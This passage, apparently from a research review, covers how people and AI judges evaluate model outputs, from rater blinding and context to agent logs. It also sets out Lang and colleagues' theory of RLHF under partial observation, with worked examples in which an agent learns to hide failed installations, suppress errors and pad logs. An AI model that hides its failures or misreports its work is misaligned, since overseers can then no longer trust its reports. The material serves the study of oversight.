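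A strongly negative index can also be a warning. In *AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder*, three raters each saw 18 pairs of treatment plans and tried to identify the plan GPT-5 wrote in each pair. They were right in 17 of 54 attempts, for an index of (17 − 37)/54, or −0.37. One rater was right only once in 18 attempts, far less often than chance would explain. That rater could evidently tell the two kinds of plan apart but mistook the human experts' plans for GPT-5's. Any bias the rater had against AI would therefore have lowered the ratings of the experts' plans.

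The formula can also mislead when there are more than two possible sources. With three models, random guessing gives one right answer for every two wrong ones, an index of −0.33. The orthodontist who was right 42% of the time would score about −0.16 if the other guesses were all wrong. With that score, the blinding would look excellent, although the rater did better than chance. Ozcan and Allaf instead used Cohen's kappa, which measures how far accuracy exceeds chance, as a fraction of the most it could. For this rater, kappa is (0.42 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or 0.13.

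AI evaluations do not appear to have adopted Bang's index. The guessing tests described here report accuracy, sometimes with kappa. The surgeons in the guideline study guessed so well that their Bang's index, pooled across both groups, would be about 0.97. Of the 142 studies reviewed in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, 80 gave no information about blinding, 41 reported blinding their evaluators, and 20 did not blind them.

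*The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool*, a checklist for judging medical studies of language models, now asks researchers to report how they checked that blinding worked, for example by asking evaluators to identify the AI answer. *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology* removed names and formatting from the answers of five models and reported that no evaluator had mentioned recognising a model. This is a weaker check than requiring evaluators to guess, because a person with a vague suspicion may not mention it.

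### AI judges and their own style

Researchers can separate the effect of a name from that of style by running the same AI judge on the same answers with and without names. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer doctors' questions and then rank all eight answers to each question. They measured self-preference by comparing the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. If a model ranks its own answer third and the others rank it fifth on average, the self-preference is +2.

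On 200 questions, the judges placed their own answers 1.24 positions too high on this measure when the names were hidden and 1.15 positions too high when the names were visible. Hiding names would therefore do very little to prevent self-preference.

Ansari and colleagues think the judges respond to familiar style, formatting or ways of reasoning. The same pattern could arise if a model treats a certain drug as the best choice, since it would then recommend that drug in its own answer and rank answers that recommend it higher. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show how often a judge was right to rank its own answer higher than the other judges did.

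Code allows a cleaner test because researchers can remove much of a program's style without changing what it does. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) showed models one solution at a time and asked whether they had written it. Corrected for how readily each model said yes, accuracy was between 49% and 58%, where guessing would give 50%. When asked to pick their own solution from a pair, most models tended to choose the longer one with more documentation.

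Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly preferred its own code when judging quality, but the preference disappeared after the researchers removed comments and standardised variable names. The model seems to have favoured a style without identifying it as its own. A trained classifier could still separate most of the stripped pairs, so a text can carry plenty of information about its author that a judge doesn't use.

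### What format masking hides

Besides removing names, researchers can make the answers look alike. At minimum, they can use the same font for every answer, as in *ChatGPT's and Claude's responses to patient questions on deep vein thrombosis*. In *AI in the Hot Seat*, a cardiologist edited the models' answers to match the style of physicians' answers without changing the medical content. The researchers also told evaluators that they were comparing twelve trainee doctors, so the evaluators had no reason to look for signs of AI.

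Other researchers acknowledge that their blinding was limited. *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information* concedes that raters might still have recognised a model's style. *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia* calls its method "model-name blinding rather than complete style blinding". In that study, each model also kept the same code letter through all 40 questions, so a reviewer who noticed that B's answers were usually good could come to expect good answers from B. Ozcan and Allaf avoided this problem by giving every answer its own random code.

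Heavier masking has a drawback, because formatting and length are part of what people get when they use a model. One example is an informal vote in August 2025, held soon after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and many users complained that the new model was cold and curt. An anonymous developer built a website where visitors compared pairs of unlabeled answers from the two models over five, ten or 20 rounds. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, the developer told both models to give short answers without formatting, because otherwise they would have been too easy to tell apart. The site also used a version of GPT-5 that answers without a separate reasoning step.

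A slight majority of the people who posted their results said they had preferred GPT-5, but VentureBeat gives no vote totals. These people chose both to take the test and to post their results, and someone who had campaigned for GPT-4o's return might not have posted a result in favour of GPT-5. The posted results therefore can't show what users in general preferred.

Even with a random sample, the masking would limit what the result shows. Some of the complaints were about short, flat replies, and the test made both models' replies short. It also left out GPT-5's reasoning mode, which was supposed to make far fewer factual errors. Most users see answers with their normal length and formatting, although VentureBeat describes what remained in the test as the core experience of most users. A person could prefer GPT-5 in this test and GPT-4o in daily use. Repeating the vote with normal answers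 and hidden names would show how much of the preference depends on presentation, though voters could more easily guess which model was which.

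## What do raters miss when they see only part of the work?

Researchers measure how much missing evidence affects ratings by having people judge the same outputs with more or less of the surrounding material. Some of the clearest experiments of this kind are still the ones machine translation researchers ran years before chatbots became popular.

### One sentence or the whole article

In 2018, Hassan and colleagues reported that their system translated Chinese news into English at "human parity". They meant that its sentences got about the same average scores as a professional translator's, with no statistically significant difference. Bilingual crowd workers rated the translations one sentence at a time.

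Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, retested the same translations by showing professional translators the human and machine versions side by side. Some translators chose the version that better expressed the meaning of the Chinese. Others chose the better English without seeing the Chinese. Both groups judged isolated sentences and complete articles, which averaged about eight sentences.

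| What raters judged | Chose the human version | Chose the machine version |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 86 | 103 |
| Meaning, whole articles | 104 | 74 |
| English, single sentences | 106 | 66 |
| English, whole articles | 99 | 44 |

When raters compared single sentences for meaning, they chose the machine's version slightly more often than the human's, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. When they compared whole articles, they favored the human version by a statistically significant margin. The machine's share of all judgments, including ties, fell from 50% for single sentences to 37% for whole articles.

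One six-sentence article was about an app that the human translator consistently called "WeChat Move the Car". The machine translation had "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees one of those sentences may find the name odd, but can't tell that it keeps changing. A rater can also miss a mistranslated ambiguous word if only an earlier sentence shows which meaning is right. The system translated each sentence separately, so it was prone to the errors that raters miss when they see one sentence at a time.

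Another possible explanation is that a vote on an article covers about eight sentences, so a small human advantage in each could add up to a clear preference, even without errors that span sentences. That might explain part of the result for English, where the human versions already led on single sentences. It fits the result for meaning less well, because there the single sentences showed no human advantage. The experiment was small, though, and the raters often disagreed (their kappas ranged from 0.13 to 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement).

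Sentence-level rating persisted largely because it was cheaper. Läubli and colleagues point out that collecting the same number of judgments on whole documents multiplies the cost by the number of sentences in each document.

### Missing expertise

The professionals in that experiment judged both sentences and articles, so expertise can't explain the change. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) instead kept the context the same and varied the raters. Crowd workers and professional translators scored the same translations from 0 to 6, and both groups could scroll through the rest of the document.

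For English to German, the crowd's average scores for ten sets of translations ranged only from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. The professionals ranked all three human translations above every machine translation, but the crowd ranked one of the three fifth, behind two machine translations. Linguists had produced that version by rewording an existing translation as heavily as they could, and Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check. So raters without expertise can mark down good work as well as miss errors.

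The rankings differed even more for Chinese to English. The crowd's favourite was a machine system that the professionals ranked seventh. The professionals' second choice was a human translation, which the crowd ranked seventh. The professionals supplied three ratings per sentence and the crowd only one, so the crowd's ranking was noisier. But noise alone wouldn't make the crowd rate nearly every translation so much higher than the professionals did.

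A separate group of professionals marked individual errors, giving 5 penalty points for most major errors and 1 for most minor ones. The best human translation into German averaged 0.75 points per sentence, and the best machine translation averaged 2.02. Most of the machine translations' points came from mistranslated words and phrases, which are easy to miss in fluent text unless the rater compares it closely with the original.

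In the 2020 contest that the translations came from, crowd workers judged English translations against a human reference, without seeing the Chinese originals. They ranked a professional human translation last of nine. This is consistent with the view that raters need the source text, but the contest also used different raters and a different scale, so its ranking can't isolate the effect of hiding the source.

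*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) notes that the studies supporting crowdsourced evaluation tested older, weaker systems. A crowd worker can spot a garbled sentence, but as systems improve, a larger share of the remaining errors probably requires expertise or context to detect. A rating method that worked for older systems can therefore fail for newer ones.

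### Who asked, and why

Chatbot answers are also hard to rate because the right answer may depend on who is asking. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) give the example "Is coffee good for you?" An answer about antioxidants may suit most people but not someone with certain health conditions. They had GPT-4o classify 3,580 queries sampled from five datasets, most of them from Chatbot Arena. About 76% were open-ended, and 18% lacked essential information.

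The researchers then used language models to invent plausible background for each query, written as up to ten follow-up questions with answers. For a trip to Switzerland, for example, the background included the traveller's budget and interests. Some raters saw only the query and two answers, while others also saw the background. The study compared three pairs of models on 100 queries per pair, and three people judged each comparison.

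The background raised agreement among human raters by 2.7 to 5.3 percentage points, from a starting range of 66% to 71%, but none of the increases was statistically significant. Agreement was weak with or without the background. The measure is lenient because it counts how many of the three raters sided with their own majority, so random voting would score between 63% and 75%, depending on how often raters called a tie.

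The background also didn't change which model human raters preferred in any of the three pairs. The largest shift was in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over Llama 3.1 405B, which shrank from 21 points to 9 as ties rose from 4% to 18%. Two rankings reversed when the models also received the background and wrote new answers. GPT-4o, for example, had lost to Gemini 1.5 Flash by 49% to 40%, but then won by 53% to 33%. But that comparison changes the answers as well as what the raters know, so it partly measures how well models use information about a user.

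The invented background may also matter less than a real user's circumstances. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), about a quarter of conversations that seemed low-risk in isolation were rated high-risk once the evaluator knew what the user had previously revealed. Only 6% to 10% of those first flagged as high-risk were no longer flagged with that context. The evaluator was apparently a language model, so these figures don't measure what people would miss. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) also found that evaluations with and without user context differed, most of all for vulnerable users.

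### The earlier conversation

*Context Does Matter* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024) directly tested how missing conversation history affects ratings. Crowd workers judged the same replies from 40 conversations about film recommendations after seeing none, some or all of the preceding conversation.

When raters couldn't see the earlier conversation, they rated more replies as relevant and more as useful. If a user asks for something similar to a film mentioned earlier, a rater who doesn't know which film it was has no basis for rejecting the recommendation, and many raters assumed such recommendations were good. Hiring more raters wouldn't fix this, because averaging their ratings removes random disagreement but not a bias they share.

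More history also helped raters agree about relevance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between raters beyond chance, rose from 0.53 with no history to 0.61 with some and 0.70 with all of it. Raters can agree and still be wrong, but relevance was fairly concrete in this task because it depended on whether the film matched the user's stated preferences.

### Confident answers and too little checking

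Raters who see a whole answer can still miss its errors if they don't check the facts. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone makes them miss more. Five models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, sometimes with an instruction to sound uncertain or authoritative. Crowd workers marked errors in the texts without seeing that instruction. The researchers checked 300 of the texts themselves to estimate the true error rates.

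| Hidden instruction | Factual errors according to crowd workers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd reported the fewest errors in the assertive texts, where the researchers found the most. Even if every error the crowd reported was real, this comparison implies that it missed about 43% of the texts with errors in the cautious group and 91% in the assertive group. These percentages are false positive rates, the shares of wrong outputs that raters accept as correct.

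These estimates are rough. The 300 checked texts covered five kinds of instruction, two of which varied the complexity of the language instead of the tone, so each figure in the right-hand column rests on about 60 texts at most. The researchers also knew what they were looking for and acknowledge that they weren't unbiased. The crowd's figures follow the majority of several raters, so an error that only one person noticed usually wasn't counted. But these problems don't easily explain why the crowd's figures and the researchers' figures moved in opposite directions.

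Lack of time was probably part of the problem. The instructions asked workers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But the job paid £0.60 for a pair of texts, and median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent under three minutes on each pair. In that time, the worker had to read the prompt and both texts and check each text for several kinds of error.

Factual errors also had little influence on overall ratings. In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues asked one group to mark errors and a separate group to score overall quality. Factual errors lowered the quality score much less than refusing a reasonable request, which lowered it most. Preference data usually contain only the overall choice, so a false statement may barely affect the data.

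Asking raters about specific errors can change this. Workers who had just checked a text for errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely. In a study by Malaviya and colleagues, raters based their choices on style and other surface features less often when they had the user's background. But they also had to check both answers against every item of the background before voting, and the checking itself may have directed their attention to content.

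### Judging an agent by its result

An agent, a model that uses software to carry out a task in many steps, produces far more material than a chatbot does when it answers a question. A rater may see only the result or a summary of the steps. *GroundEval* (2026) cites earlier research showing that training on final answers alone can reward faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes two kinds of hidden choice: assumptions the agent makes when instructions are incomplete, and departures from what the user asked for.

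*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how people check this kind of work, using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots. In the first of three studies, twelve employees of a technology company ran several tasks at once. They could correct the agent as it worked, but ten of twelve attempts to calculate a family's savings on aquarium passes still ended in a wrong answer. In another task, the agent often missed recipes because it didn't scroll down to a section whose heading was already visible.

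One participant ordered side dishes along with a pizza. The log recorded that the agent had added three items to the shopping cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. Because the log itself was wrong, the participant needed to see the cart, not just the full log, to catch the error.

In the second study, people used different summaries to judge whether an agent's answer to a finished task was correct. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary built around the task's specification. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the process had seemed reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still read the wrong price, so a clear account of the plan may reassure raters without helping them find the mistake.

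The third study tested a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't consider meaningful. Participants were also more confident in the agent when they missed an error. With twelve participants, the study was too small to rule out a moderate gain in accuracy. It also compared ways of displaying the agent's work, so it doesn't measure how much worse people would do if they saw only the answer.

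*When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) cites a comparison that addresses this question more directly, but its judges were AIs. A judge that saw only final outputs disagreed with the human majority on 31% of decisions about coding tasks, compared with 0.3% for a judge that examined the work step by step. The second judge was itself an agent, so the judges differed in more than what they saw.

### Can raters see too much?

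Some researchers worry that extra material will tire raters and make them less accurate. The film study seems to support this. When Siro and colleagues asked raters how useful a reply was, agreement between raters (kappa) rose from 0.64 with no conversation history to 0.68 with some, then fell to 0.56 with the full conversation.

But overload probably doesn't explain that drop. The complete conversations had 10 or 11 turns of about 14 words each, or about 150 words in total. Siro and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to ambiguity. Raters judging usefulness could also see the user's next message, which sometimes left it unclear whether the recommendation had helped. The full history probably gave them more grounds for different interpretations. If so, the lower agreement may reflect a real difficulty that raters with less information couldn't see.

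Agent logs are long enough that they may overload readers. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies found the display repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises two other small studies with similar results. In one, four software engineers paid less attention as a task went on and overlooked details of the assistant's work. In the other, seventeen developers said in interviews that they relied on spot checks instead of a full review.

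A shorter record helps raters only if whoever shortens it keeps the parts that could reveal an error. Suppose one step in a 200-step log is wrong, and a rater has time to read 40 steps. If the rater picks them at random, the chance of seeing the wrong step is 20%. A prepared 40-step extract that includes the wrong step 70% of the time would improve on that. But if the agent prepares the extract and leaves out its own mistake, the rater has no chance of seeing it.

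The film study offers some evidence that a little well-chosen context can be enough. Showing raters the user's first request gave ratings about as consistent as showing the whole conversation, with much less work, probably because the users stated their preferences early and rarely changed them. In a long coding session, the crucial instruction might come much later.

None of these experiments shows that raters became less accurate when they received more material. The evidence of overload is that people reading agent logs skip parts and still miss errors. This is a reason to organise the logs better, but not necessarily to withhold material.

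| Missing item | Error it can hide | Evidence | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest of the document | Names or terms that change between sentences | Läubli and colleagues: the machine's share fell from 50% to 37% when raters judged meaning in whole articles | Good for the translation systems of 2018, though from few raters |
| The source text | A fluent mistranslation | Freitag and colleagues: contest raters without the Chinese ranked a human translation last of nine | Weak, because the raters and the scale also differed |
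| Expertise | Subtle mistranslations; raters may also penalise correct but free wording | Freitag and colleagues: professionals and crowd workers ranked the same translations differently | Strong for translation |
| The user's background | Advice that doesn't suit the person asking | Malaviya and colleagues: small rises in agreement and no change in rankings when the answers stayed the same | Weak for human raters |
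| The earlier conversation | A reply that ignores an earlier request | Siro and colleagues: raters without the history gave more positive ratings | Moderate: a direct test, but only 40 conversations about films |
| Time or incentive to check facts | False statements, especially in a confident tone | Hosking and colleagues: crowd workers reported errors in 2.2% of assertive texts, the researchers in 24.6% | Moderate for the effect of tone; weak for time, which nobody varied |
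| The agent's actions and their actual results | Skipped sources, unstated assumptions and false reports of success | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues: people missed errors even with a detailed log | Weak: twelve people per study, who compared displays of the agent's work |

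## What does a model learn from raters who see only part of its work?

Training a model on many ratings that missed errors can do more damage than a single wrong rating, because it rewards whatever made the errors hard to see. Lang and colleagues worked out mathematically what a model learns in this situation, assuming that raters know what they value and lack only some of the facts about what the model did.

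### From what happened to what training infers

Let s be the full record of an episode, including everything the model did and everything that happened as a result. The episode's return, G(s), is what the episode would be worth to a rater who knew all of this. Lang and colleagues compute it by adding up rewards for the states the episode passes through.

The rater sees only an observation o(s) of an episode s, such as a log file or a final answer. Different episodes can produce the same observation, so the rater has to guess which one occurred. The belief B(s | o) is the probability the rater assigns to episode s after seeing o. The rater values an observation at the average return of episodes, weighted by this belief. When the rater compares two observations, these averages replace the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula.

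Standard RLHF ignores the guessing and treats each choice as a judgment of the whole episode. Given unlimited comparisons, and if each state always looks the same to the rater, it infers the following return, apart from an added constant that makes no difference:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) × G(s′), summed over all episodes s′.

Two episodes that look the same get the same G_obs, however much their true returns differ.

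The training algorithm then adjusts the model's policy π, which is how likely the model is to take each action in each situation. Let J(π) be the policy's average true return and J_obs(π) its average G_obs. Developers want J to be high, but the algorithm raises J_obs. Better work can raise J_obs, but so can work that only looks better given what the rater believes. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on preference data without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

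### An illustration with a software installation

In an example adapted from Lang and colleagues, with invented numbers, an agent tries to install a program and the rater sees only the log. A successful installation is worth 6, and a failure with a visible error message is worth −1. A hidden failure is worth −3, because the user carries on without knowing about it.

A success and a hidden failure leave the same clean log. The rater thinks a clean log has a 0.8 probability of coming from a success, and so values it at 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × (−3) = 4.2. The agent can also write a detailed log that proves the installation worked. Reading it lowers the value of a success to the user by 1, from 6 to 5.

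| What happened | What the rater sees | True return G | Inferred return G_obs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, normal log | Clean log | 6 | 4.2 |
| Success, detailed log | Proof of success | 5 | 5 |
| Failure, shown | Error message | −1 | −1 |
| Failure, hidden | Clean log | −3 | 4.2 |

When an installation fails, the agent gets a training reward of 4.2 for hiding the failure and −1 for showing it, so it learns to hide failures. When an installation succeeds, the agent gets 5 for a detailed log and 4.2 for a normal one, so it learns to write detailed logs that the user would rather not read.

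### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure the rater's mistakes in each direction separately. An episode's overestimation error is the amount by which it looks better than it is, and its underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)) and E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

In the illustration, the rater overestimates a hidden failure by 7.2 and underestimates a success with a normal log by 1.8. Averaging the overestimates over the episodes that a policy π produces gives Ē⁺(π), and averaging the underestimates gives Ē⁻(π).

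A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher than those of a reference policy. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its true average return J are both lower than the reference policy's. In other words, the model performs worse because it does too much to give the rater an accurate picture. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through past work, so that the supervisor is well informed but there is no time left to plan. Neither definition requires that the model intend to mislead anyone.

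Suppose that half of all installations succeed, and that the agent can decide what to log after the result is in. It then has four main policies available.

| Policy | J | J_obs | Ē⁺ | Ē⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal logs, failures shown | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Detailed logs, failures shown | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal logs, failures hidden | 1.5 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Detailed logs, failures hidden | 1.0 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 0 |

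Training favours the last policy, which is the worst of the four for the user and shows both deceptive inflation and overjustification compared with the best policy. With these numbers, J_obs happens to rank the four policies in exactly the reverse of their true order.

Lang and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.5 that when training goes wrong in this way, deceptive inflation, overjustification or both must appear, provided that each state always produces the same observation. More precisely, let π* be a policy that maximises J, and π_obs one that maximises J_obs. If π_obs does not maximise J and π* does not maximise J_obs, then π_obs shows at least one of the two behaviours relative to π*.

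The proof uses the identity Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ = J_obs − J, which holds for every policy and can be checked in the rows of the table. Going from π* to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so J_obs − J grows. Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ must then grow too, which can happen only if Ē⁺ rises or Ē⁻ falls. A rise in Ē⁺ together with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a fall in Ē⁻ together with a lower J is overjustification.

The theorem classifies what has gone wrong once training has picked an inferior policy, but it doesn't establish how often that happens or how much harm it does. It also describes the best possible policy under J_obs, which real training may never reach. A policy that misleads raters can still be the right choice. Lang and colleagues give an example in which raters overestimate the chosen action, even though it is the best one available.

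### Would a more suspicious rater help?

At any level of trust in clean logs, the rater in the illustration rewards the agent for hiding failures, writing detailed logs, or both. If p is the probability that a clean log means success, the rater values a clean log at 6p − 3(1 − p), or 9p − 3. Hiding a failure gets the agent a higher rating when this value is more than −1, so when p is above 22%. Writing a detailed log does so when the value is less than 5, so when p is below 89%. A very suspicious rater therefore stops the agent from hiding failures but makes it prove every success, while a very trusting rater saves the user from the detailed logs but rewards hiding.

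No value of p leads to the best policy, since a clean log would have to be worth more than 5 after a success and less than −1 after a failure. Lang and colleagues construct a similar case in which raters may use any rule to choose between observations. The best action and a worse one usually look the same, but the best one occasionally produces a different, recognisable outcome. If raters prefer the usual appearance, the model learns the worse action, because it produces that appearance every time. If they prefer the other outcome, the model learns a third action that always leads to it.

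In Lang and colleagues' installation example, the agent first installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have skipped it, or it may have tried, failed and suppressed the error message. When an installation is likely enough to succeed to be worth trying, and hiding a failure makes the outcome 1 point worse for the user, the agent learns to suppress errors unless the rater is at least 83% sure that a log that doesn't mention CUDA means a hidden failure. When the chance of success is below a third, the agent should not try to install CUDA. But as long as success is possible, an agent given standard training never learns this, however suspicious the rater is.

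A second example involves NumPy, a software library that installs without displaying a success message. Suppose the installation works half the time and a long log makes the result worth 1 less to the user. A rater who thinks there is more than a 30% chance that silence means success teaches the agent to skip the installation, because the agent gets credit for it without risking a visible failure. If the rater puts the chance below 30%, the agent learns to install NumPy and write the long log. When Lang and colleagues simulated both examples with calculated choices in place of human raters' choices, the trained agents behaved as predicted in all but four of the settings.

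### What if the rater knew exactly which model it was?

In these examples, the rater believes the same thing about a clean log whichever policy produced it. Lang and colleagues also consider a rater who knows the policy exactly, knows how the environment works, and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. For that rater, J_obs(π) = J(π), so every policy's average rating matches its true average performance.

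In the illustration, suppose this rater knows that the agent writes normal logs and hides every failure. Half the clean logs then come from successes, so each is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−3) = 1.5, which is the policy's true average. If the rater knows that the agent shows its failures, a clean log is worth 6, and the average including the visible failures is 2.5, which is also the true average for that policy. Lang and colleagues point out that such a rater could give correct feedback without observing anything, by calculating how well the policy does on average.

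However, only the averages are correct. When the agent hides its failures, the rater gives 1.5 both to successes worth 6 and to failures worth −3. These ratings would put the four policies in the right order, but they couldn't be used to identify any failed installation. The same clean log would also get different ratings depending on which policy produced it, but a reward model that receives only the log can assign it only one score.

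*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that people who know an AI's fixed policy and the rules of its environment can form calibrated beliefs, even if the AI interferes with what they see. (Beliefs are calibrated if things a person considers 70% likely happen 70% of the time.) They don't need to know the exact policy if they have a calibrated estimate of which policies are likely. This is a special case, but it provides some support for telling raters which model version they are rating, since reliable statistics about that version could help them form such an estimate.

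Suppose version 1 of the agent writes normal logs and hides one failure in four. Out of eight attempts, four succeed, three fail visibly and one fails silently. Four of the five clean logs are successes, so the rater who put the probability of success at 0.8 was right about version 1. Version 2 hides every failure, which lowers the correct probability to 0.5 and the value of a clean log from 4.2 to 1.5. A rater who knows these rates and sees the version number can adjust, but one who doesn't know that the version has changed will keep giving 4.2.

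But a version name contains none of these rates. A rater who sees "Version 2" can infer that something may have changed, but not that the agent now hides four times as many failures. The rater would also need to know how often installations fail and how this version behaves with these instructions and tools. A name does carry a reputation, and the landing-page experiment by Morabito and colleagues found that even false descriptions of a model affect its ratings.

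Naming the version helps even less during training, because every update changes the policy. Emmons and colleagues show that when an AI changes between rounds, a person can have calibrated beliefs if they know the initial policy, the rule by which it changes and how the environment works. A human rater of a large language model could hardly know all that. The rater also can't tell from a checkpoint's name how later training will change the model.

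*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly, but a rater who prefers it may train an imperfect car to drive over the edge. In the paper's experiment with human raters, using priming to change their beliefs about an agent's capabilities significantly changed their preferences.

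According to Dandekar and colleagues' theory, the most useful belief is an accurate one about what the agent will be able to do after training. Raters see the agent before training, so even complete knowledge of that version could mislead them. The researchers treat the ideal belief as a theoretical reference point and don't propose calculating it in practice.

Along with the version name, a developer could give raters measured rates, such as how often the agent hides failures. To measure these rates, someone has to check a sample of the agent's work using the full records. The developer could also ask people who have seen those records to rate the sample, which would avoid much of the guessing.

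### When the ratings fit more than one set of values

Another approach is to correct the training without changing the raters. Given the rater's belief B, a program might be able to infer the true return G from the ratings. Lang and colleagues show that this is possible only in some cases, even with unlimited ratings and perfect knowledge of B.

In the illustration, the ratings of a clean log reveal only that

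0.8 × (value of success) + 0.2 × (value of hidden failure) = 4.2.

The true values, 6 for a success and −3 for a hidden failure, satisfy this equation, but so do 3 and 9. A rater who valued a hidden failure three times as much as a success would therefore give the clean log the same rating. More comparisons with clean logs won't determine which pair is correct, and a program that infers 3 and 9 will train the agent to hide failures even though it models the rater's belief correctly.

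Their general result says that an inferred return G̃ fits the ratings if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ meets two conditions. Its average under the rater's belief must be zero for every observation, and it must be possible to build it by adding up rewards for individual states. In the notation of linear algebra, G′ lies in ker B ∩ im Γ, where Γ is the operation that adds up the rewards. Lang and colleagues call this set the ambiguity. In the illustration, replacing 6 and −3 with 3 and 9 changes the values by −3 and +12, and 0.8 × (−3) + 0.2 × 12 is indeed zero.

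The ambiguity disappears if zero is the only G′ that meets both conditions. This happens in the NumPy example because the ratings of other episodes fix the rewards of enough states. In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same with error suppression on or off, so the ratings determine only an average of the values of those two outcomes. A return that fits the ratings can then place a huge value on succeeding with suppression on, which gives the agent a reason to suppress errors every time.

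A second kind of observation can also reveal how the rater values a success and a hidden failure, if the rater has a different belief about how likely each is. Suppose another log could also come from either one, but the rater considers them equally likely and values the log at 1.5. This gives a second equation, and the only values that satisfy both are 6 for a success and −3 for a hidden failure.

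When the ratings remain ambiguous, correcting for the rater's belief is not necessarily safer than ignoring it. Lang and colleagues describe a case in which the ratings are consistent with the worst of three actions being the best. In another, optimizing for some of the returns that fit the ratings leads to worse behaviour than standard RLHF.

### Modelling what the rater believes

Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four versions of their installation examples, again using calculated choices instead of human ones. Standard training never found the best policy. Training that took the belief into account found it in three of the four cases, but the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck because the ratings were still ambiguous. The correction can therefore work in a tiny environment when the program receives the exact belief.

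Nobody knows exactly what a real rater believes, and beliefs can differ from person to person. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the inferred return, provided there is no ambiguity. How small the errors must be depends on the observations. In the illustration with two kinds of log, suppose a program assumes that the rater's probability of success for the clean log is 0.75 instead of 0.8. It infers 6.9 for a success and −3.9 for a hidden failure, fairly close to the true values. But if the rater's probability of success for the second log is 0.78 instead of 0.5, the two logs provide almost the same information, and the same small mistake yields 2.7 for a success and 8.7 for a hidden failure.

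People also don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest instead modelling beliefs about features, the higher-level properties that people care about. They cite an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved because they thought the hand had grasped the ball, when it was only in front of it. A program with an accurate model of their beliefs could attribute the approval to grasping and train the robot to grasp the ball.

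Feature beliefs would be easier to specify, but they don't automatically remove the ambiguity. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if combinations of the rater's beliefs about different observations can reproduce the features of every possible episode. They also show that the program can use a broader belief model than the exact one, as long as the broader model can represent every return and pattern of feedback that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity itself. They propose building such models from the internal representations of large AI models. This is still theoretical, and developers would have to find out whether those representations match what raters believe.

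Raters' beliefs also change, partly in response to the training. In the illustration, the trained agent writes a detailed log after every success, so a clean log now always means a hidden failure. A rater who notices this will lower the value of a clean log from 4.2 to −3, and interpreting the new ratings with a model of the rater's old belief will then give wrong results. Further training on the new ratings would make the agent show its failures, since a visible failure is rated −1 and a hidden one −3. But the agent would still write a detailed log after every success, so its average return would be 2.0, when 2.5 is possible.

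The theory also assumes that raters are Boltzmann-rational, which means that the larger an option's advantage in expected value, the more often they choose it. Lang and colleagues concede that real people don't behave this way, but call the assumption optimistic and expect real problems to be at least as bad. Their example with unrestricted choice rules supports their view of the danger, because it shows that less orderly raters can't always prevent the failure. The assumption is a bigger weakness for the proposed correction. If a tired rater picks the shorter log to save time, a program that attributes every choice to beliefs and values will draw the wrong conclusion about what the rater wants.

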